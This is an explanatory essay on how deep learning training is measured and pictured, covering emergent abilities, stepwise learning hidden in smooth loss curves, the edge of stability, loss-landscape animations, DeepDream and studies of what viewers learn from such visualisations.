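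Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped for long answers, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In published claims about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image networks whose error fell smoothly with size, for example by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

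Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The chance of clearing it rises suddenly as the height of the athlete's jump steadily increases. The post still rejects the conclusion that all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks need every step to be right, and nobody may know the steps until a model can do the task. A smooth loss curve then doesn't show which tasks the next model will solve.

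Wei, a co-author of the 2022 paper, argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show whether anything sudden happened inside the model.

### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

An appendix to the 2022 paper had already addressed the objection about scores. It showed three tasks where performance still jumped under scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. BLEU and ROUGE are poor controls, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that both can change sharply when the error per token changes only slightly. Wei's better example is transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has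 a large kink. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also lists this task among those where discontinuities remain. Schaeffer and colleagues had stated that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. For models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, scores on two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually rose. On the exam questions, the probability of the correct choice, a continuous measure, also began to improve only at that point. The change is more a bend in the curve than a jump, but no one could have predicted it by extending the flat part.

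Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some jumps disappear. It improved even before the threshold, but a better Brier score doesn't always mean that a model has got better at the task. With four choices, a model that puts all its probability on a random answer has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every choice 25% has a score of 0.75 (lower is better), though neither is better than chance at picking the right answer. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly as models become less overconfident, even if they get no better at the task.

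Chance differences between training runs can also produce a sudden jump in performance as model size increases. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, runs with different random seeds split into successes and failures, even when measured by a continuous loss. If 10% of small models and 90% of large ones succeed, with a steady rise in between, one run at each size will probably show a sudden jump somewhere. An average over many runs at each size would show a gradual rise, even though each model either succeeded or failed.

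Researchers have to follow a model through training to find out whether the model itself changes suddenly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* for Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model saw the digits 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to predict 9. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied widely between seeds, and some small models never learned the task, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

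Even a plot of probability can exaggerate a jump. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is invisible on an axis from 0 to 1, although it lowers the loss on that token by 4.6. Baherwani and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence than such a plot. They took the model from just before the jump and gave up to 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns those heads had just after it. This recovered most of the improvement. Some gain was guaranteed because they had chosen the heads for their effect on the same prompt, but the size of the gain suggests that the missing attention patterns were what had held the model back.

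*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. It considers it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Smooth curves made of steps

Conversely, a smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning. Suppose a curve averages the loss on 1,000 tokens, and at each step the loss on one more token drops from 5 to 1. The average then falls by 0.004 per step, and the curve looks like a straight line. The induction bump is visible because induction heads help with so many tokens at once.

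Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found this pattern in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and as many as 300 billion training tokens. They fitted the loss on each token with an S-shaped curve,

*ℓ*(*t*) ≈ *ℓ*_after + *Δ* · [1 − *σ*(*λ*(*t* − *τ*))],

where *Δ* is the size of the drop, *λ* its steepness, *τ* the time of its midpoint, and *σ* a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Most drops happened early, with fewer and fewer later on. Adding up drops of one standard shape at the measured times closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell.

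An S-shaped fit gives every token a midpoint, even if its loss fell gradually, so the fit alone doesn't prove that learning was sudden. The midpoints are still useful, whatever the shape of the drops. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave more weight to texts with many midpoints between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then continued training from step 2,000. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

In their examples, the loss on the same token dropped at nearly the same time in three runs, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that timing varied greatly between seeds. The results may differ because the first group looked at tokens in ordinary text, while Baherwani and colleagues chose prompts that depend on a few special attention patterns.

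*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) split performance by grammatical rule instead of by token. The training loss fell smoothly while the model learned different rules at different checkpoints. For most rules, accuracy improved over the same period as a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between a correct sentence and an incorrect one.

Splitting the loss by example still misses skills that many examples share. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore also splits it by direction in weight space. For example, in the one training step of the six-weight network from the first section, the weight from x₁ to the first neuron had a gradient of 8 and changed by −0.08, so it gets credit for a change of 8 · (−0.08) = −0.64 in the loss. The credits for all six weights add up to −1.2, but the loss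 fell by only 0.83 because the gradient shrank during the step. The method therefore adds a correction for curvature. It also replaces single weights with directions along which the loss curves strongly at some checkpoint, and calculates the credit separately for each example.

The researchers tested the method on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the columns, but it did not reveal carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the column to the right. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits involved one, which is close to chance, since about half of random additions carry into any given column after the first. When the method used single weights as its directions, the highest share was 79%, and when it used the high-curvature directions, it was 97%. The researchers gave the method no information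 about carrying, so this is good evidence that it can find a skill that can't be seen in the loss curve.

They also reported that 35.5% of the groups had a "breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. This figure is harder to interpret because they define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve speeds up most, and every curve has such a point, even one made of random noise. Running the same calculation on noise would provide a baseline.

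On English text, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The method needs very frequent checkpoints, and the researchers have used it only on models with up to 40 million parameters.

### Stages of development

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for stages using the local learning coefficient, a measure that does not require a list of skills. It describes how much freedom the weights have to change without raising the loss. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε* to the power *λ* as *ε* shrinks, where *λ* is the coefficient. For a single weight with loss *w*², the range of allowed weights has width 2*ε*^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. For the flatter loss *w*⁴, the width is 2*ε*^(1/4), so *λ* is 1/4. A lower value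 means more freedom, or a simpler model.

In practice, the researchers sampled nearby weights with noisy training steps, as for the susceptibilities in the previous section, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They did this throughout the training of a small model of the same kind as the one behind the rainbow serpent. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient levelled off. The last two columns of the table show how much space each stage would fill in a plot running from step 1 to step 50,000.

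| Steps | What the model learned | Ordinary time axis | Logarithmic time axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which | 2% | 63% |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases; use of position | 11% | 18% |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token | 4% | 2% |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads | 17% | 6% |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found | 66% | 10% |

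Separate measurements supported the descriptions. For example, zeroing the model's information about position began to hurt performance only in the second stage. In that stage, the future induction heads and the heads that support them also began to use the same directions in the residual stream, before induction heads were detectable in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Like the progress measures for grokking, these shared directions reveal preparation that the loss curve doesn't show.

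The researchers looked for these changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and with enough measurements some would match the boundaries by chance. Similar boundaries in other training runs make a chance match less likely. The coefficient also shows only that something changed, so the researchers still had to find out what.

### Where an event seems to happen

The table's last two columns show how strongly the axis affects what a reader notices. The first stage is a sliver at the left edge of the plot on an ordinary axis, but it fills most of the plot on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width.

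A logarithmic horizontal axis can also make steady change look sudden. Suppose a loss shrinks by 1% at every step. The curve is steepest at the start on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one it looks nearly flat at first, drops sharply around step 100 and then levels off, although nothing about the learning changed at that step. A steady rise can look like a jump in the same way. If a score is 1 at a billion parameters, 10 at ten billion and 100 at a hundred billion, it follows a straight line on an ordinary axis but rises sharply at the end of a logarithmic one.

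Better Programming's *There are no "emergent abilities" in LLMs* and Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (2023) raised this objection to the logarithmic axis in plots of emergent abilities. Wei replied by redrawing one plot with a linear axis, and a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. Wei also argued that the logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers increase model size by multiplying it. The axis explains some steep curves, but it can't explain a score that stays at chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises, since a flat line is flat on both axes.

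The choice of axis affects even the stage boundaries that a program draws. Hoogland and colleagues measured the slope of their curve against the logarithm of time, which equals the slope per step multiplied by the number of steps so far. A perfectly level stretch has zero slope on either axis, but their program also treated slopes below a small threshold as level. With their measure, the same slight drift per step produces a slope 19 times as large at step 17,000 as at step 900.

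Smoothing makes noisy curves easier to read, but it can shift an event in time and make a sudden change look gradual. A common method sets each plotted value to 99% of the previous plotted value plus 1% of the new measurement. If the loss drops instantly at step 1,000, the smoothed curve is only halfway down at about step 1,069 and 90% of the way down at step 1,229. Averaging over the 100 steps on either side avoids this delay, but the curve then starts to fall at about step 900, before the actual drop.

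Du and colleagues suspected that test scores had been smoothed when they read data points off published plots for Meta's LLaMA models. Early in training, the largest model seemed to do worse on tests than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing could explain this if it paired each loss with an older, lower score. They couldn't check this because Meta had not released the checkpoints.

Even without smoothing, the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely an event can be dated. After step 512, the Pythia checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, and Baherwani and colleagues placed each leap midway between the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. The date can be off by up to 500 steps, and a leap that looks instantaneous on the plot may have taken hundreds of steps.

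## Animations made for the public: the ball rolling downhill

In most popular explanations of training, a ball or a glowing line travels down a smooth three-dimensional surface whose height represents the loss. The animated mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown describes gradient descent as walking downhill on a cost function, another name for the loss. In *Gradient Descent*, the course provider DeepLearning.AI explains it with a hiker in the dark who can see only the ground underfoot. Understanding Data's *Loss landscape* lets visitors drop a ball on a surface "shaped to make the classic behaviours happen on demand".

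The picture gets two important things right. Training uses only the slope at the current weights, like the hiker in the dark, and nobody writes the solution by hand. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains that computers can recognize cats although no programmer had to define what a cat looks like.

The picture also simplifies a great deal. 3Blue1Brown's example network reads handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 10 outputs. It has 13,002 weights and biases, and a drawn surface can show only two of them. A real ball has momentum that can carry it through a small hollow, while plain gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, though many training methods add momentum. A ball also moves continuously, whereas gradient descent moves in steps, so step size matters.

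### How large a step can be

Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *λ*, the loss at distance *x* from the lowest point is ½*λx*² above the minimum, and the slope is *λx*. A step of size *η* subtracts *ηλx*, so

new *x* = *x* − *ηλx* = (1 − *ηλ*)*x*.

Every step multiplies the distance by the same number. The table shows what happens with a step size of 0.01 and a starting distance of 1.

| Curvature | Multiplier | Distance after 10 steps | Motion |
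|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.001 | Straight towards the bottom |
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.001 | From side to side, getting closer |
| 200 | −1 | 1 | Back and forth forever |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.6 | From side to side, getting further away |

Descent diverges when the multiplier is below −1, which happens when *λ* is greater than 2/*η*. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue. Momentum raises the limit, in its most common form to (2 + 2*β*)/*η*, where *β* is the share of the previous step that carries over. With *β* = 0.9, the limit is 380 instead of 200.

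In Understanding Data's demonstration, a ball whose step size is too large bounces across the valley floor indefinitely, because an outer bowl keeps it from escaping. The page says that on a real loss surface, which has no such bowl, the bounces would grow until training diverged, but this isn't what usually happens in real networks.

### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they call the sharpness. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01.

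The sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as the formula predicts. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. But training did not diverge. It continued at the "edge of stability" of the paper's title, where the sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above and the loss often rose over short stretches but kept falling over long ones.

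In another run, Cohen and colleagues waited until the sharpness had settled at 200, then reduced the step size at step 6,000, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new limit. This is good evidence that the step size had been holding the sharpness down, rather than the valley's walls just happening to be that steep. They found the same pattern in eleven small network designs, in larger image classifiers and in a transformer. In June 2026, Cohen still called it the typical behaviour of gradient descent in slides for a talk, posted by the Swedish research network ELLIIT (2026).

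A smaller step size can avoid the edge, but training then takes far more steps. When the researchers trained a version of the image classifier VGG in steps small enough to imitate a smooth descent, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the network finished in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16. The limit at that larger step size is only 12.5, so the smoothly rolling ball would have passed through regions almost 180 times as sharp as those where the faster run could settle.

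These figures apply to full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses in practice. With small batches, the sharpness does not settle at a value you can calculate from the step size, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) introduces a counterpart for small-batch training. Sharpness also rises less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy tasks.

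### Why the bouncing doesn't get out of hand

The usual drawing gives the valley the same shape along its whole length, which hides why training recovers. The steepness of the walls doesn't affect the loss on the valley floor, but partway up a wall, moving along the valley to where the walls are gentler lowers the loss. When the network bounces between the walls, the gradient therefore also pushes it towards places where they are gentler.

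Two weights are enough to show this. The loss is ½*sx*², where *x* is the position across the valley and *s* is the curvature of its walls. The slope in the *s* direction is ½*x*², which is zero on the valley floor and grows with the square of the distance from it. With a step size of 0.01, the limit on curvature is 200, and training starts with *s* just above it.

| Step | Position across the valley, *x* | Curvature, *s* | Loss |
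|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 205.0 | 41,000 |
| 1 | −21.0 | 203.0 | 44,800 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 200.8 | 47,000 |
| 3 | −21.8 | 198.5 | 47,200 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 196.1 | 45,200 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 193.8 | 41,200 |

The loss rises for three steps, and a viewer who saw only those steps might conclude that training had failed. Meanwhile the curvature falls below 200, after which the swings shrink. In a real network, training raises the sharpness again once the swings are small, and the cycle repeats. Damian and colleagues worked out this explanation in 2023.

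Following every bounce is difficult, especially when several directions reach the limit together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe the path that remains when the bounces are averaged out. For one bouncing direction, this central flow is

d*w*/d*t* = −*η* [∇*L*(*w*) + ½*σ*²∇*S*(*w*)].

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* is the loss, *S* is the sharpness, and ∇ marks a gradient. Without the second term, this is gradient flow, the path of an ideal ball that always moves straight downhill in tiny steps. The second term steers towards lower sharpness. Its strength, *σ*², is the average squared size of the swings, and only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at the limit:

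*σ*² = 2⟨∇*S*, −∇*L*⟩ / ‖∇*S*‖².

The numerator measures how fast plain descent would raise the sharpness. The faster the sharpness would rise, the larger the swings must be to hold it back.

The researchers built the formula to keep the sharpness at the limit, so its success there is not evidence that it is right. Better evidence comes from a small vision transformer, where the formula accurately predicted the size of the swings, and the central flow stayed close to the actual weights while gradient flow drifted away from them. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, even when the measured loss goes up and down. A smoothly descending ball is therefore a fair picture of the averaged path, as long as the ball bends away from the steepest way down to avoid narrow parts of the valley. The derivation is informal, and nobody has proved that gradient descent must follow the flow.

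Why the sharpness rises at all is less clear, and the central-flow paper does not explain it. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) criticizes earlier theories for describing what happens near the limit without explaining why training approaches it from any starting point. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only if it would settle above its starting value and the effective step size allows the increase.

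Even the simplest case needs three quantities: the swing across the valley, the sharpness, and the progress in all other directions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that their own flat cartoons must omit one, such as the sharpness or the swings. On their companion website, *How does gradient descent work?*, they start with the familiar parabola and then animate curves of the loss, sharpness and swings as a real network trains. These curves look less like a landscape, but they are all measured. They also note that loss curves rarely have such exaggerated spikes in practice, because training usually uses random batches.

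### Getting stuck in a valley

A ball rolling down a drawn surface can easily get stuck in a hollow that isn't the lowest. According to the popular Welch Labs video *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI* (2025), this idea led Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers to dismiss gradient descent at first as a way to train networks. In *Introduction to Deep Learning Theory*, from the MIT research centre CBMM, a lecturer joked about parents who draw a landscape full of bad minima to scare a child back to bed, then asked why real training does so much better than the drawing suggests.

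The popular answer is that a flat point traps the ball only if the surface curves upwards in every direction. If each direction had an even chance of curving upwards, all of them would do so about one time in 1,024 with ten weights and one in 10³⁰¹ with a thousand. With that many weights, a flat point would almost certainly be a saddle with a way down. *Gradient descent algorithms*, an article in the online mathematics magazine Plus, gives a version of this argument and concludes that gradient descent has a very good chance of reaching the global minimum.

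That conclusion goes too far. Directions in weight space are not independent coin tosses, as the six-weight network from the first section shows. If its incoming weights were (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −1) and every input were positive, both neurons would output zero on every example. All six gradients would then be zero, and training would never change the weights. Training may also fail to follow a downward direction that exists. Böttcher and Wheeler found downward directions at trained networks, and SGD failed on Li and colleagues' 156-layer network without skip connections. The argument does show that an ordinary hollow in a drawing of two weights is poor evidence of a trap in the full space.

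The Welch Labs video also shows how a plot of the loss landscape changes during training. The plot is a slice, taken along random directions, through the landscape of a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters. Viewers see a "wormhole" open and carry the model into a valley, rather than a point travelling down a hillside.

A loss with three weights, *x*² + *y*² + *z*², has the same effect. Suppose the plot shows *x* and *y*, both already zero, while training lowers *z* from 3 to 0. The point never moves on the page, but the surface under it sinks from 9 to 0. The slice has moved along *z*, which the plot leaves out, while the full landscape has stayed the same. A viewer can conclude that training found lower loss outside the drawn plane, but the sudden opening comes from the plotting method.

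### DeepDream and networks in the browser

Google published another famous set of images in June 2015, in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The images showed clouds turning into birds, and birds and insects appearing in pictures of leaves. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), the software, DeepDream, "grew into a small art movement".

DeepDream uses the same gradient ascent as feature visualization, but it starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already detects. Suppose a dog unit has an activation of 3 and a bird unit has an activation of 1. If the program increases half the sum of their squares, it weights each unit's influence on the next change by its activation, so the dog unit counts three times as much. Each step makes the picture slightly more dog-like, which raises the dog unit's activation for the next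 step. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers produce whole objects.

The animals appeared because the network was trained mostly on photographs of animals. A network trained on pictures of places produced architectural patterns, even when the program started from random noise. This suggests that the motifs reflect what each network learned to distinguish. The program had to amplify a faint response many times to make the bird, so the image doesn't show that the network would classify an ordinary cloud as a bird.

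DeepDream's makers also used synthesized images to look for mistakes. When they generated images of dumbbells with one network, the results included muscular arms. They suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm. This hypothesis could be tested with photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

In TensorFlow Playground, visitors train a small network to separate orange and blue points on a plane. By watching the boundary form, they can correctly conclude that simple units combine into complicated shapes, and they can see the effect of changing the step size. Each neuron has a picture of its activation at every point on the plane. These pictures leave out almost nothing, because the network takes only two coordinates, and at 100 levels per coordinate there are 10,000 possible inputs. For a digit image of 784 pixels, each either black or white,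 there are about 10²³⁶, and the neurons of a large model cannot be pictured this completely.

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a web page that runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the visitor's browser. Visitors type their own text, follow the numbers through the layers and see the probability of each possible next token. They can also change the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. Everything on the screen comes from an actual calculation, so viewers can trust the order of operations it shows. The page doesn't explain why training gave the weights their values, or what most of the intermediate numbers represent.

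### A wall of numbers

Some pictures made for the public are deliberately unreadable. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) presents GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as 577 spreadsheets. The first has 50,257 rows and 12,288 columns, and even printed in tiny type it would be taller than the Empire State Building. All 577 would cover Central Park five times. The row for "dog" in GPT-2 begins 0.06, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, −0.04, and no reader could tell from these numbers that they relate to dogs. The piece nevertheless concludes that people can see inside these models and that researchers are learning more about how they work.

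The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of advanced AI, describes Llama 3.1 405B at length to show that modern AIs are "grown rather than crafted" (*A Full Description of an LLM*). Another page on the site, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, argues that they don't. It compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could say what every number in it meant. The page puts interpretability at less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, but acknowledges that nobody calculated this figure.

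The wall of numbers contributes little to this argument. A printout of Deep Blue's memory would look just as meaningless, although its engineers understood it completely. The addition network's embedding also looks like noise, yet Nanda and colleagues explained most of what it does with five frequencies. The picture would look the same whether or not anyone understood the model, so it can't be evidence either way. It does support the claims that the model is enormous and that nobody chose its numbers one by one. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a reply to people who want to build AI from other components, grants that the raw numbers are unintelligible but suggests that giant matrices may still be the best option.

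The comparison with Deep Blue is a much better argument, because it concerns what engineers can explain and predict. The same page describes a success with Llama 3.1-8B, which had answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce found that units associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses were strongly active. When they suppressed the units for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that a similar bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) takes a middle position. It compares the builders to gardeners who tend a tomato plant without knowing how it works, but reports that researchers have begun to explain how models represent concepts and carry out simple tasks.

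### What viewers take away

Only experiments can establish what viewers learn from a picture. Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer on 90 people who knew little about generative AI. They randomly assigned each person to the web page, an illustrated blog post or a series of 3Blue1Brown videos, cut to cover the same material. Everyone then took a seven-question quiz without access to the material.

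Users of the web page got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the web page group did, but scored as low as the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a coherent story can create an illusion of understanding. The DINOv2 results showed a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

The tool's makers ran the study, two of the three instructors who helped set the learning objectives were co-authors, and the statistical tests looked only for differences in the tool's favour. The researchers also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for signs of inattention or too little use of the material. Every group used the material, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned, and the researchers didn't test participants again later. One participant still described temperature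 as "how much creativity I want it to have", an idea the tool was supposed to correct.

Understanding a model's design is also different from knowing when to trust its answers. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas had people guess ages from photographs with a model's help. Saliency maps did not significantly change people's accuracy or trust, and neither did random maps. By contrast, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, without making them more accurate overall.

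Michael and colleagues (2013) found that adding a brain image to an article had little or no influence on how readers judged its reasoning. They ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people to try to replicate a well-known 2008 study, and combined their data with the original results. In that study, McCabe and Castel reported that readers rated the reasoning in articles about the brain more highly when a brain image accompanied the text, which seemed to suggest that scientific pictures are persuasive in themselves. Given the later finding, anyone who claims that a glowing network or a wall of numbers sways the public needs evidence about those particular pictures.

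None of these experiments tested the rolling ball. In *Think about local minima in thousands of dimensions*, Sharda describes picturing a model stuck in a local minimum until the Welch Labs video corrected the idea. This is only one viewer's experience. A proper test could show some people the ball and others the measured curves from the central-flows website, then ask both groups what happens to the loss when the step size doubles and whether a rising loss means training has failed.
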